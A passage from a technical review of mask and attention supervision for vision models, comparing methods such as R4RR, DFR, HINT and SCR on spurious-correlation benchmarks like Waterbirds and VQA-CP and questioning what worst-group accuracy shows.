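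A mask can break this tie. Suppose the annotator has marked $x_b$ as irrelevant and the penalty is $\lambda w^2$. For any value of $v+w$, the total is now lowest when $w=0$ and the bird feature does all the work. The penalty applies to every image, including those where bird and background agree, so it doesn't need counterexamples. (In a real network, the penalty acts on a map that only estimates $w$, so lowering it need not lower $w$.)

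The results fit this account well. AFR's worst-group accuracy fell by 52 points between the two versions of Waterbirds, to about the level of ordinary training, while R4RR's fell by 2.3 points. Using 600 validation counterexamples to choose AFR's settings made no visible difference, presumably because none of the 165 candidate networks had been trained on any counterexamples. A developer with 600 counterexamples could put them in the training set, but Yang doesn't test how well that would work.

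*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a similar figure for AFR, 88.9 ± 1.9% on Waterbirds-95, using a CLIP model built on ConvNeXt. It lists no AFR result for Waterbirds-100. The paper's own method, BAP, is meant to produce image features that stay the same when the background changes. The paper reports that BAP is nearly as robust on Waterbirds-100 as on Waterbirds-95.

How much masks help depends on how complete the confounding is. With a few hundred counterexamples among several thousand images, reweighting took less effort than mask supervision and did slightly better. Masks are most useful when the training data contain no counterexamples, which is also when a developer is least likely to notice the shortcut.

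### Digits, meat and people

Decoy MNIST is another fully confounded training set, in which grey patches reveal the digit. Yang trained a small convolutional network on it, again five times per method, and reports accuracy on all digits and on the worst digit.

| Method | Decoy MNIST, worst digit | Decoy MNIST, all digits | Red meat, worst class | Red meat, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0 | 45.9 ± 2.7 | 48.0 ± 4.5 | 67.3 ± 0.3 |
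| AFR | 0.0 | 44.6 ± 3.2 | 58.2 ± 2.4 | 60.7 ± 1.9 |
| GALS | 26.9 ± 22.8 | 73.2 ± 11.3 | 57.0 ± 1.5 | 71.9 ± 0.3 |
| Linear probe on CLIP | 76.2 | 88.3 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| R4RR | 95.8 ± 1.3 | 96.6 ± 0.1 | 60.9 ± 3.4 | 73.2 ± 1.0 |

R4RR almost eliminated the problem on Decoy MNIST, but the developer had already named the shortcut in R4RR's list of background terms. As on Waterbirds-100, AFR did no better than ordinary training, which is expected when every training image fits the shortcut.

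A score of zero on the worst digit doesn't always mean that a model used the patch. CLIP also scored 0.0% there when Yang used it without training it on the digits. It had never learned which brightness goes with which digit, so it must have missed that digit for some other reason, although Yang describes this as the same failure as in ordinary training. The linear probe, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's fixed features, did learn from the confounded images and still scored 76.2% on the worst digit without any maps. Good features seem to protect considerably against the shortcut in this case, though they didn't on Waterbirds-100, where the same kind of probe scored 24.6%.

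The red-meat photographs are closer to an ordinary application. They have no planted shortcut, but the training images include wrong labels and distracting side dishes, and the test images are cleaner. R4RR raised accuracy on the worst of the five classes by 12.9 points over ordinary training, and average accuracy by 5.9. Its lead over AFR and GALS on the worst class is within the variation between runs, and the linear probe had the best average. AFR raised worst-class accuracy by about ten points but lowered the average by 6.6. In Petryk and colleagues' original GALS experiment, average accuracy rose from 67.4% to 71.2%, a gain similar in size to Yang's.

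In the GALS experiment on photographs of people, the training set had more than twice as many images labelled "man" as "woman", and the test set had 500 of each. With ordinary training, the network labelled 66.8% of the women and 83.6% of the men correctly. GALS raised accuracy for women to 74.2% but lowered it for men to 79.8%. Weighting the classes, without any maps, lowered accuracy for men almost as much, to 80.2%, and raised it for women only to 68.0%.

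Most of the large gains come from two datasets in which the experimenters planted the shortcuts. Yang acknowledges that real shortcuts may be weaker, overlap with each other or be harder to define. On the red-meat photographs, the only one of Yang's datasets without a planted shortcut, the gain is modest. The R4RR figures come from an undergraduate honours thesis, and I know of no independent replication.

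### Large pretrained models

Many developers now start from networks much larger than the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, which was a natural choice in 2019. Some do very well on Waterbirds without mask supervision. *$A^2$* reports 94.9% worst-group accuracy for DINOv2 ViT-G, a vision transformer with 1.1 billion parameters that learned its features without labels. This is higher than R4RR's 87.1% and AFR's 90.4% with a ResNet-50.

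The model did get some help in locating the bird, because the experimenters cropped each image to its centre. A centre crop works like using the same crude region mask for every picture, and it suits Waterbirds because most of the birds are in the middle. For the smallest DINOv2 model, with 21 million parameters, worst-group accuracy was 78.7% with centre crops and 32.4% with random crops. That 46-point difference is much larger than the 16 points gained by going from the smallest model to the largest. The high score thus depends partly on a large model and partly on most of the dataset's birds being centred.

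*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) tests a mid-sized DINOv2 model on a harder task, naming bird species, with ordinary and changed backgrounds. The table shows accuracy on each.

| Use of masks | Ordinary backgrounds | Changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| None, first version | 89.2% | 76.6% |
| None, second version | 91.6% | 68.4% |
| Supplied mask applied early | 91.4% | 88.8% |
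| Supplied mask applied late | 90.7% | 74.8% |
| Mask found by the model (iFAM) | 90.4% | 86.2% |

The two unmasked versions lost 12.6 and 23.2 points of accuracy when the backgrounds changed, so pretraining had not removed the model's dependence on the background. Removing the background before the network processed the image reduced the drop to 2.6 points. Masking the features late in the network gave no clear benefit, because they already contained information from the background.

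These experiments remove parts of the image or its features, whereas attention supervision only adds a penalty during training. A developer would need a mask for every new image, so the supplied masks are more of an upper limit than a rival method. *SegDebias* (2025) avoids this requirement by running a segmentation model at test time. It uses the segments to reduce the background's influence on CLIP without retraining, and reports the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds among the methods it compares.

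It is unclear how much a mask *penalty* would add to a model like DINOv2 ViT-G. R4RR relies on class activation maps, which don't apply directly to transformers, and Yang leaves that extension to future work.

### Fine-tuning with 1,500 masks

An older experiment did apply a penalty to pretrained transformers, and tested them on a much wider range of images than Waterbirds offers. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, took seven transformers already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on three images from each of 500 classes, 1,500 in all. For every image they computed a relevance map $R$, an attribution map that combines the attention layers with gradients. The loss was

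$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,(2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bg}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fg}}) + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bg}}$ is the mean squared relevance on the background, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fg}}$ penalizes relevance below 1 on the object. The foreground term has a much smaller weight so that the network can still concentrate on a distinctive part of the object. The last term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}}$, is a cross-entropy that uses the network's own prediction as the label, so it rewards confidence whether or not the prediction is right. It is meant to keep the outputs close to those of the original network.

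The table shows accuracy for ViT-B, one of the mid-sized networks, and the average change over all seven, using masks drawn by people.

| Test images | ViT-B before | ViT-B after | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 81.5% | 80.3% | −0.8 |
| ImageNet-v2, a similar test set | 71.1% | 70.0% | −0.3 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that fool classifiers | 16.0% | 24.1% | +5.8 |
| ObjectNet, objects with varied backgrounds and angles | 35.1% | 42.2% | +5.0 |
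| ImageNet-R, art and other renditions | 33.8% | 36.3% | +2.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.4% | 36.2% | +0.9 |

These results are roughly what we would expect if the networks had come to rely less on backgrounds. Accuracy rose most on photographs with unusual or misleading surroundings and least on sketches, which often have no background. It fell slightly on the original test set, where the usual backgrounds still help. But ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects, and the networks improved on synthetic images of rotated objects too (by 7.1 points for ViT-B), so relying less on backgrounds may not fully explain the gains.

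Human-drawn masks were unnecessary. With masks from TokenCut, which finds objects using the features of a self-supervised transformer, accuracy rose by an average of 6.1 points on ImageNet-A and fell by 0.5 on ImageNet's validation set.

Accuracy also rose for the 500 classes that had no images in the fine-tuning set. Averaged over the three mid-sized networks, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 6.4 points for the classes with masks and 6.7 points for the others. On the original validation set, accuracy fell by 1.9 points for the classes without masks but did not fall for those with masks.

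Chefer and colleagues compared their method with the 2017 loss and GradMask, which they adapted for fine-tuning. On ViT-B, the 2017 loss raised ImageNet-A accuracy to only 18.9%, while the new method raised it to 24.1%. About half of this gap seems to come from the confidence term. When they replaced that term with a cross-entropy on the true labels, as in the 2017 loss, their method scored 21.5%. This version did not lower accuracy on the original test set (81.7%, compared with 81.5% before), so a developer can give up some robustness to keep ordinary accuracy.

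They also removed the terms of the loss one at a time. For ViT-B on ImageNet-A, dropping the object term made no difference, while dropping the background term lowered accuracy from 24.1% to 19.1%. Accuracy on the original test set fell to 77.8% without the confidence term, and to 66.0% with the background penalty alone, since a network can satisfy that penalty by giving everything zero relevance. The main comparison has no run with the confidence term alone, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning without masks would have helped.

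Better pretraining raised accuracy more than the masks did. Before fine-tuning, AR-L, the most accurate of the seven networks, scored 34.7% on ImageNet-A, compared with 19.0% for ViT-L, which is the same size but was pretrained differently. The masks still helped AR-L, raising its accuracy to 42.1%.

### Ordinary test sets

Hundal and colleagues tested CAMAL on breast ultrasounds and images of pets and flowers. They used 10-fold cross-validation, which splits a dataset into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. Any shortcut in the training images is therefore likely to work on the test images too. The table shows mean accuracy with ordinary training and with CAMAL.

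| Network | Breast ultrasound | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.1 → 84.1 | 73.9 → 78.2 | 90.1 → 92.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 71.9 → 83.8 | 72.8 → 81.5 | 92.6 → 93.5 |
| EfficientNet | 83.3 → 85.6 | 83.4 → 85.6 | 94.9 → 95.6 |
| ViT | 70.3 → 82.3 | 86.6 → 84.0 | 88.6 → 93.8 |
| Swin V2 | 85.3 → 87.8 | 89.4 → 90.8 | 97.0 → 97.5 |
| MaxViT | 89.0 → 89.6 | 93.8 → 93.9 | 98.6 → 98.2 |

CAMAL had the higher mean in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The average gain was 3.1 points and the median about 2.2. Hundal and colleagues report that most of the improvements are statistically significant, but they tested only for improvement. Their one-sided test could not have shown that the 2.6-point drop for ViT on pets was a significant loss.

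The largest gains were over weak baselines, while MaxViT, the strongest baseline on all three datasets, gained almost nothing. Ordinary ConvNeXt scored eight points below ResNet-18 on the ultrasound images, although it is usually the better network. The likely reason is its learning rate of 0.001, which is high enough to destroy what a network learned in pretraining. Alshami and colleagues used a rate less than a hundredth as high for the pretrained part of a ConvNeXt of the same size. The ordinary ViT had standard deviations of 10.7 points on ultrasound and 9.9 on flowers, which suggests that training went badly wrong in some of the ten runs. CAMAL may have made training more stable in these cases, but a developer might get the same benefit from a lower learning rate.

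CAMAL's mask penalty more plausibly produced these gains by reducing overfitting to details that don't recur in the test images, or by steadying the training, than by removing a shortcut. Removing a shortcut that works on the test images should lower accuracy, as it apparently did slightly for Chefer and colleagues.

In a preprint, Hundal and colleagues also added the penalty to agents that learn to play scenes from the video game Doom. Across four scenes with five trials each, the agents with masks earned a higher average score, but the difference was not statistically significant.

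## What does a high score on a spurious-correlation benchmark show?

R4RR more than doubled worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100, but that doesn't establish that the network now recognizes birds by looking at birds. For that, the background must affect the predictions less than before, its remaining effect must be close to zero, and the network must have replaced it with the bird rather than some other feature. A higher score doesn't guarantee any of these conditions.

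### Perfect accuracy with the background still in use

If the two-feature classifier from earlier has a weight of 2 on the bird and 1 on the background, a waterbird adds 2 to the score and a landbird subtracts 2. A water background adds 1 and a land background subtracts 1. The classifier predicts "waterbird" when the score is positive.

| Image | Score | Probability of the right label |
|---|---|---|
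| Waterbird on water | 3 | 95% |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | 73% |
| Landbird on water | −1 | 73% |
| Landbird on land | −3 | 95% |

The classifier gets every group right, so its worst-group accuracy is 100%. But it still relies on the background. Replacing a matching background with a mismatched one cuts its confidence from 95% to 73%. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the score, so any background weight between 0 and 2 would give the same accuracy.

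Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a network's raw scores for a Waterbirds image are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone.

The classifier's reliance on the background causes errors when the bird is hard to see. If a heron half hidden by reeds adds only 0.5 to the score, a land background lowers the total to −0.5 and the classifier gets the image wrong. Suppose the evidence from the birds follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation $s$. Accuracy on images with the wrong background is $\Phi(1/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 97.7% for $s = 0.5$ and 84.1% for $s = 1$. The background has the same weight in both cases, so the 14-point difference comes entirely from how much the evidence from the test birds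 varies.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derive a formula with the same structure. Let $r_{\text{spur}}$ measure how strongly the final layer uses the directions in which the background shifts the network's features, and $r_{\text{core}}$ how strongly it uses the directions that separate the classes. In the usual case, where the groups with unusual backgrounds do worst,

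$$\text{worst-group error} = \Phi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}r_{\text{spur}} - \tfrac{1}{2}r_{\text{core}}\right).$$

The error depends only on the difference between $r_{\text{core}}$ and $r_{\text{spur}}$. A network with $r_{\text{spur}} = 4$ and $r_{\text{core}} = 8$, which uses the background heavily, has the same 2.3% error as one with $r_{\text{spur}} = 0$ and $r_{\text{core}} = 4$, which does not use it. A training method can therefore raise worst-group accuracy by increasing the bird's influence without changing the background's.

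In this example, accuracy in the other groups would distinguish the two networks, since the first would make almost no errors on matching backgrounds, while the second would have a 2.3% error rate in every group. This is a good reason to report accuracy for all the groups and not just the worst. Reporting every group doesn't help with the classifier in the table, which has perfect accuracy in all four.

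### What a low score shows

The same arithmetic makes a low score much more informative than a high one. In the noise-free example, the classifier fails on unusual backgrounds only if the background outweighs the bird. The backgrounds in Waterbirds were chosen when the dataset was built, so little else differs between the waterbirds on water and those on land. If a network recognizes waterbirds on water but misses similar ones on land, the background is the obvious explanation.

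The comparison has to be between groups with the same label. A network that classifies every image as "landbird" also has a worst-group accuracy of zero, but it misclassifies waterbirds regardless of the background.

Even then, a poor score doesn't necessarily mean that the network learned a shortcut from the training labels. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50s, all pretrained on ImageNet, on four versions of Waterbirds. They tested each network on ordinary test images and on images of birds against plain grey. The numbers are worst-group accuracies.

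| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the last row learned the bird labels from images without scenery, so it couldn't have learned from those labels that water goes with waterbirds. It still scored only 75.2% on ordinary images, about the same as the network trained on the usual 95% version. Unfamiliar scenery apparently lowers a network's accuracy even when the network has learned no rule about that scenery. A worst-group accuracy in the seventies could therefore come from a learned shortcut or from unfamiliar scenery, though the background interferes with the answer in either case. The 38.4% is harder to explain without a learned shortcut, especially since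 the same network classifies the birds well once the scenery is removed.

The benchmarks are good at exposing a bad classifier. If a network scores 38.4%, its developer has strong grounds to doubt that it relies on the right features, even without a heatmap.

### Retraining only the last layer

The grey-background column also shows that all four networks could recognize birds about equally well. They differed in how much the background interfered. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore proposed Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which changes only how the last layer combines the network's image features.

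A developer first trains the network as usual, then runs a small set of held-out images through it, with equal numbers from every group, and records the features that reach the last layer. Finally, the developer fits a logistic regression to these features and replaces the last layer with it. Retraining the last layer takes minutes on a single graphics processor, even for a large ImageNet network. Kirichenko and colleagues report that this method matched or beat much more elaborate ones on the standard benchmarks.

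The two-feature classifier shows why balanced images help. With $\ell$ again for the cross-entropy at a given margin, half the images have a margin of $v+w$ and half have $v-w$, so the average loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell(v+w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell(v-w) \;\ge\; \ell(v).$$

The inequality holds because $\ell$ is convex, and the two sides are equal at $w = 0$. The best weight for the background is zero, whatever weight the bird has. The features $x_o$ and $x_b$ don't change.

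This evidence suggests that the fault in an ordinary Waterbirds network lies mostly in the last layer. The network has learned to represent the bird, but its last layer puts too much weight on the background. Retraining that layer leaves the background information in the features, and Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results when the task was to classify backgrounds, so another new last layer could make the network rely on the background again.

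They also tested this on images made of two halves. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to learn, and the bottom half was a harder picture that defined the label. When the halves always agreed in training, the networks relied on the top half alone and scored 0% in the worst group. Training a new last layer still recovered high accuracy when the bottom half showed other digits or items of clothing. It worked much less well when the bottom half showed cars and trucks, which are far more complex than the digit above them. Reweighting a network's features can't help if the network didn't learn a usable one in training.

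A large gain in worst-group accuracy from mask training therefore doesn't show that the masks taught the network to recognize birds. The network already had features for recognizing them, even after training on Waterbirds-100. This supports the earlier guess that R4RR mainly makes the network use features it already has. It also suggests that retraining the last layer on a balanced selection of the Waterbirds-100 validation images, which takes little work, might achieve much of what the reference maps achieve.

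A class activation map can change for the same reason, because it uses the last layer's weights. Retraining that layer can move the highlighted area from the lake to the bird without changing any feature map.

### Other routes to a high score

Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that someone has defined. On Waterbirds, it can reveal that a classifier relies on the background, but not that it relies on a feature that correlates with the label in all four groups.

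Pasting could produce such a feature. Suppose, hypothetically, that seabird photographs tend to have bright skies, and that cutting out the birds leaves a thin bright rim around many waterbirds and few landbirds. The rim would stay with the bird on any background, in training and in testing. A network that switched from using the water to using the rim would get a much higher worst-group accuracy but would still be right for the wrong reason. The benchmark has no group that would reveal this. A region mask might not help either, because the rim lies along the edge of the bird.

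*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that data outside benchmarks rarely divides cleanly into combinations of label and spurious feature, and that the available groups often miss the actual spurious feature. For example, a hospital might compare accuracy across scanner models when the classifier relies on a marker that some technicians place on the film.

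Tuning can also raise a score. Yang tunes with counterexamples, which is typical. Kirichenko and colleagues note that the rival methods they review all choose their settings on validation images with many examples from the minority groups. DFR depends on such images even more directly, because it needs a group-balanced set for retraining.

Label errors also affect scores, most of all where images are scarce. On Waterbirds-95, a method that weights all groups equally gives each of the 56 waterbirds on land as much weight as 62 landbirds on land, so one wrong label among the 56 has as much effect as 62 wrong labels in the larger group. If 5% of a group's test labels are wrong, a perfect bird classifier can't score above 95% in that group.

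Wrong labels can even raise the score of a network that relies on the background. When one of the mislabelled Western Meadowlarks appears over water, that network's answer is marked right, while the answer of a network that recognizes the bird is marked wrong.

The smaller test groups in Waterbirds have 642 images each, so at an accuracy of 85% the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. A lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that one method is better, unless repeated runs and a comparison on the same images support it.

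### Do benchmarks agree about the best method?

A method that scores well on one spurious-correlation benchmark may score badly on another, which suggests that worst-group accuracy does not measure a general ability to ignore spurious features. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 methods. Results on Waterbirds agreed only mildly with those on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour goes with perceived gender. They correlated negatively with results on NICO++, which shows objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, rock and dim light. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

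The methods' scores were about equally spread out on the two benchmarks, with standard deviations of 6.2 points on Waterbirds and 5.8 on NICO++, so neither ranking is just an arbitrary ordering of methods that score about the same.

The results in Park and colleagues' paper, which proposes a method called SCER, show a similar reversal. PDE, which enlarges the training set in stages, and ElRep, which limits the size of the final features, both do very well on Waterbirds. Both do worse than ordinary training on MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs and the spurious feature is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors.

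| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 82.6% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 78.1% |
| ElRep | 88.8% | 72.1% |
| SCER | 91.2% | 86.7% |

Tuning could explain part of this. The Waterbirds figures for PDE and ElRep come from the papers that introduced them, while the MetaShift figures come from a common set-up. If tuning is part of the explanation, that is still a warning, because the methods' success would then depend on careful tuning for each dataset.

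Bell and colleagues then asked which benchmarks are worth trusting. They propose three requirements. Ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others. Different methods should get different scores. And benchmarks that pose a similar problem should rank the methods similarly. To measure how similar two problems are, they train one network normally and another with extra weight on small groups, and compare the probabilities the two assign to the correct labels $Y$ of the worst test group's images $X$:

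$$K = \log\frac{P(Y \mid X,\ \text{reweighted network})}{P(Y \mid X,\ \text{ordinary network})}.$$

A high $K$ means that the spurious feature is a large part of what makes the task hard. $K$ was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 0.18 for MetaShift and −0.47 for NICO++. These differences partly explain the disagreement, because a method that suppresses a dominant background helps little when the background isn't the main difficulty.

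$K$ also uses probabilities, which can differ even when accuracy doesn't. In the counterexample, the classifier gives a waterbird on land a probability of 73%, but would give 88% with the background weight at zero. Both versions have perfect accuracy, but the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 0.19, so comparing them would reveal the reliance on the background.

ImageNetBG, a benchmark with altered backgrounds, failed all three requirements. An ordinary network's accuracy hardly differed between its groups (a standard deviation of 0.65 points), so there was no real worst group to improve. Waterbirds did well, and tied with Citybirds for the highest score on the third requirement. Bell and colleagues built Citybirds from Waterbirds by replacing the scenery with streets and farmland. The two have the same group sizes and the same $K$, so it would be surprising if they gave different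 results, and including both in the comparison probably raises both scores.

They advise computing $K$ for one's own dataset and using whichever method did best on the benchmark with the closest value. In eight tests, the method chosen this way beat the method with the best average over all benchmarks six times, but the mean gain was only about 0.35 points. Similar values of $K$ evidently don't guarantee that the same method will work, since on MetaShift the chosen method reached 72.3%, while the method with the best overall average reached 75.9%.

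A high rank on Waterbirds is evidence of how well a method handles Waterbirds and similar benchmarks such as Citybirds, but it isn't good evidence that the method will help with other kinds of shortcut. Mask training has been tried on too few of these benchmarks to assume it is an exception.

### From one shortcut to 124

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large survey of the field, describes the narrowness of the tests as an unsolved problem. It says that most benchmarks cover a few spurious features chosen in advance and may hide a model's weakness to others. It also says that the field has no consistent way to tell "whether mitigation was successful for the right reasons", and cites work on detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, where models that used shortcuts could still look accurate on test images from outside sources.

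In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) attempted a broader test for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. To find shortcuts for their benchmark, SpuriVerse, they started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious feature, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For example, a model might answer that it is raining when the image shows a person holding an umbrella in sunshine.

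For each case, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. A case stayed in the benchmark if at least one of three models was 30 percentage points more accurate on the pictures without the feature. This left 124 shortcuts, each with the original question and the ten synthetic pictures that contain the feature.

That filter tests reliance directly by changing the feature, but it uses only ten pictures per side. If a feature had no effect and a model was right half the time on both sets, the model would still show a difference of at least 30 points in the expected direction about 13% of the time. With three models making independent errors, about a third of such features would pass. The actual pass rate was 64%, so most of the shortcuts are probably real, but some may have passed by chance.

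All 15 models tested scored below chance on the original questions. The best got 37.9%, against 40.7% for guessing, while on ordinary questions from the same sources the models got between 64% and 85%. GPT-4o's 15.3% is partly a result of how the questions were chosen, since they were ones it had already failed. The other models' scores are more informative, although questions that defeat one model are likely to be hard for others too. The results show that training on huge, varied image collections had not removed the problem by early 2025, when the newest of these models came out, but they don't describe current systems.

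Yang, Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on some of the shortcuts and tested it on others. Training on the original questions raised its accuracy on unseen shortcuts from 35.2% to 45.6%, and training on the synthetic pictures raised it to 78.4%. They suggest that the model learned a general skill of looking at the whole scene instead of the dominant cue.

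But its overall performance fell by about 14 points. They take this as a sign that models need shortcuts for some of their ordinary accuracy. Another possibility is that the model learned to avoid the obvious answer. In SpuriVerse the striking feature always points to a wrong answer, so a model could score well by, for example, rejecting "rain" whenever an image shows an umbrella. It would then fail on ordinary questions, where an umbrella usually does mean rain.

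This kind of overcorrection is less likely to earn a high score on Waterbirds. A network that learned to predict "landbird" for every image containing water would do well on landbirds over water but fail on waterbirds over water, so its worst-group accuracy would be close to zero.

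## Do the gains come from looking at the right regions?

Training with a mask provides information about where the object is, but it also changes the training in other ways. The extra loss competes with the classification loss, can lower the network's confidence in its training labels, and often comes with its own schedule and learning rate. Any of these changes could weaken a shortcut by itself. To separate their effect from that of the location information, researchers can repeat the training with control masks that are random, inverted or irrelevant, and measure how much of the gain remains.

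### Random cues in visual question answering

The best-known experiment of this kind was done in visual question answering (VQA), a related task in which a model receives a picture and a question, such as "Is this food sweet?", and picks an answer from a list. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested two methods, HINT and SCR, that train such a model to base its answers on the regions people find relevant.

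Both methods had produced large gains on VQA-CPv2, a benchmark built so that the typical answers differ between training and test questions. Among yes/no questions, for example, "no" is more common in training and "yes" in the test. A model that answers from the question alone therefore does badly. VQAv2 is the ordinary version, in which the typical answers are the same in both.

The underlying model, UpDn, divides the picture into regions that an object detector proposes. The sensitivity of answer $a$ to region $i$, with feature vector $v_i$, is the sum of the derivatives of the answer's probability:

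$$S(a, v_i) = \sum_j \frac{\partial P(a)}{\partial v_{ij}}.$$

HINT penalizes the model when these sensitivities rank the regions differently from a human attention map. SCR penalizes it when an unimportant region has a higher sensitivity than an important one, or when the region that matters most for the right answer matters even more for a wrong one.

Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned UpDn with the human cues and then with control cues. For the irrelevant cues, they replaced each human importance score $s$ with $1-s$, so the model had to favour the regions people had ignored. For the random cues, they drew every score from a uniform distribution. The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs.

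| Fine-tuning | VQA-CPv2, training | VQA-CPv2, test | VQAv2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, irrelevant cues | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, random cues | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| SCR, irrelevant cues | 75.7% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
| SCR, random cues | 70.0% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
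| Penalty without cues | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

On the benchmark's test set, the choice of cues made almost no difference. Even random scores, redrawn in every pass through the data so that no region stayed important for long, gave 48.1% with HINT and 49.2% with SCR. The differences between human and control cues were not statistically significant. That alone wouldn't prove that the cues are equivalent, but the differences were at most 0.2 points, compared with a gain of eight or nine points.

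Every method that raised test accuracy lowered training accuracy, by between 6 and 14 points. This fits the proposal by Shrestha and colleagues that the gain came from the extra loss term making the model forget which answers were common in training. Forgetting this helps only when the test set reverses which answers are common, and otherwise it hurts, which would explain the drops in accuracy on VQAv2.

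To test this idea, they designed a penalty that uses no regions at all. It pushes the score of every answer towards zero, whether the answer is right or wrong:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{BCE}(P, \text{answers}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(P, 0).$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) treats each possible answer as a separate yes-or-no prediction. Applying the penalty to a fixed 1% of the data gave 48.9%, more than HINT achieved with human cues.

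Such a penalty could weaken a model's tendency to give the most common answer. Suppose that "no" is right for 70% of the training questions of some type, "yes" is right for 30%, and the model uses only the question. Without the penalty, its best probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. With $\lambda = 1$ they are half as large, 0.35 and 0.15. "No" still scores higher, but the gap between the raw scores behind these probabilities shrinks from 1.69 to 1.12, so weaker evidence from the picture could now change the answer.

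### What the average hides

Most of the improvement came from yes/no questions, as the accuracies by type of answer show.

| Fine-tuning | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 12.0% | 47.2% |
| HINT, human cues | 65.2% | 13.8% | 47.5% |
| SCR, human cues | 70.3% | 11.5% | 48.0% |
| SCR, random cues | 74.7% | 12.2% | 45.1% |
| Penalty without cues | 69.8% | 11.3% | 47.8% |

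The original model did worse than chance on yes/no questions. It could have gained several points just by no longer favoring "no", and more by favoring "yes". Judging by the overall averages, about a third of the test questions are yes/no, so HINT's 24-point gain on them accounts for nearly all of its overall gain. Accuracy on counting questions, which require the model to find objects, hardly improved with any method.

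On "other" questions, SCR reached 48.0% with human cues and 45.1% with random cues. This difference doesn't show in the overall average because random cues did better on yes/no questions. But the penalty without cues reached 47.8% on "other" questions, so the human cues may only have avoided some damage that random cues caused.

Any two HINT models trained with control cues were both right or both wrong on 94% to 97% of the test questions. For a control-cue model and the human-cue model, the figure was only 90% to 92%. The human cues therefore had some effect of their own, but it did not raise accuracy.

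Shrestha and colleagues also measured how often correct answers were improperly grounded, meaning that the region with the highest sensitivity was not among the three that people considered most relevant. Even after training with human cues, this was true of 70.2% of correct answers with HINT and 80.2% with SCR. The percentages were higher for the control versions.

HINT raised the rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and the human scores from 0.01 to only 0.10, and random cues raised it to 0.05, so the human cues barely changed which regions the model was sensitive to. The experiment is strong evidence that HINT and SCR did not get their gains from the right regions, but it can't show how a model would perform if training had made it use those regions.

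### A shortcut in the question

The result may also not carry over to image classifiers. The shortcut in VQA-CPv2 is a link between the wording of a question and its answer, so a mask over the picture can't mark it as irrelevant. The shortcut in Waterbirds is in the background of the picture, so a penalty on the background targets it directly.

Answering "no" less often helps on VQA-CPv2 because "yes" is more common in the test set. On Waterbirds, predicting "landbird" less often would raise accuracy on waterbirds but lower it on landbirds. Class weighting is designed to correct a bias towards one label, and in Yang's experiments it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100. R4RR raised both worst-group accuracy and the average over the groups by a wide margin, which a shift towards one label can't do.

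Lower confidence can't explain R4RR's gain either. In the two-feature classifier, halving both weights makes every prediction less confident but doesn't change its sign, so the predicted label stays the same. To get more labels right, training has to change the weight of the background relative to that of the bird.

This rules out the exact mechanism that Shrestha and colleagues propose, but an added loss or a new learning rate could still disrupt a rule the network has learned, so that the network relies on other features instead.

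Their recommended check also needs adapting. They advise researchers to report training accuracy, because a model that uses the right regions shouldn't lose much of it. But on Waterbirds-100, a model can reach high training accuracy by using either the bird or the background.

### Replies from VQA research

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, start from the finding that gains persist with random cues and argue that supervision can do better. Their method combines four objectives:

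- the model should answer correctly when it receives only the important regions;
- it should be as uncertain as possible when the important regions are missing;
- its answer should stay the same when unimportant regions change;
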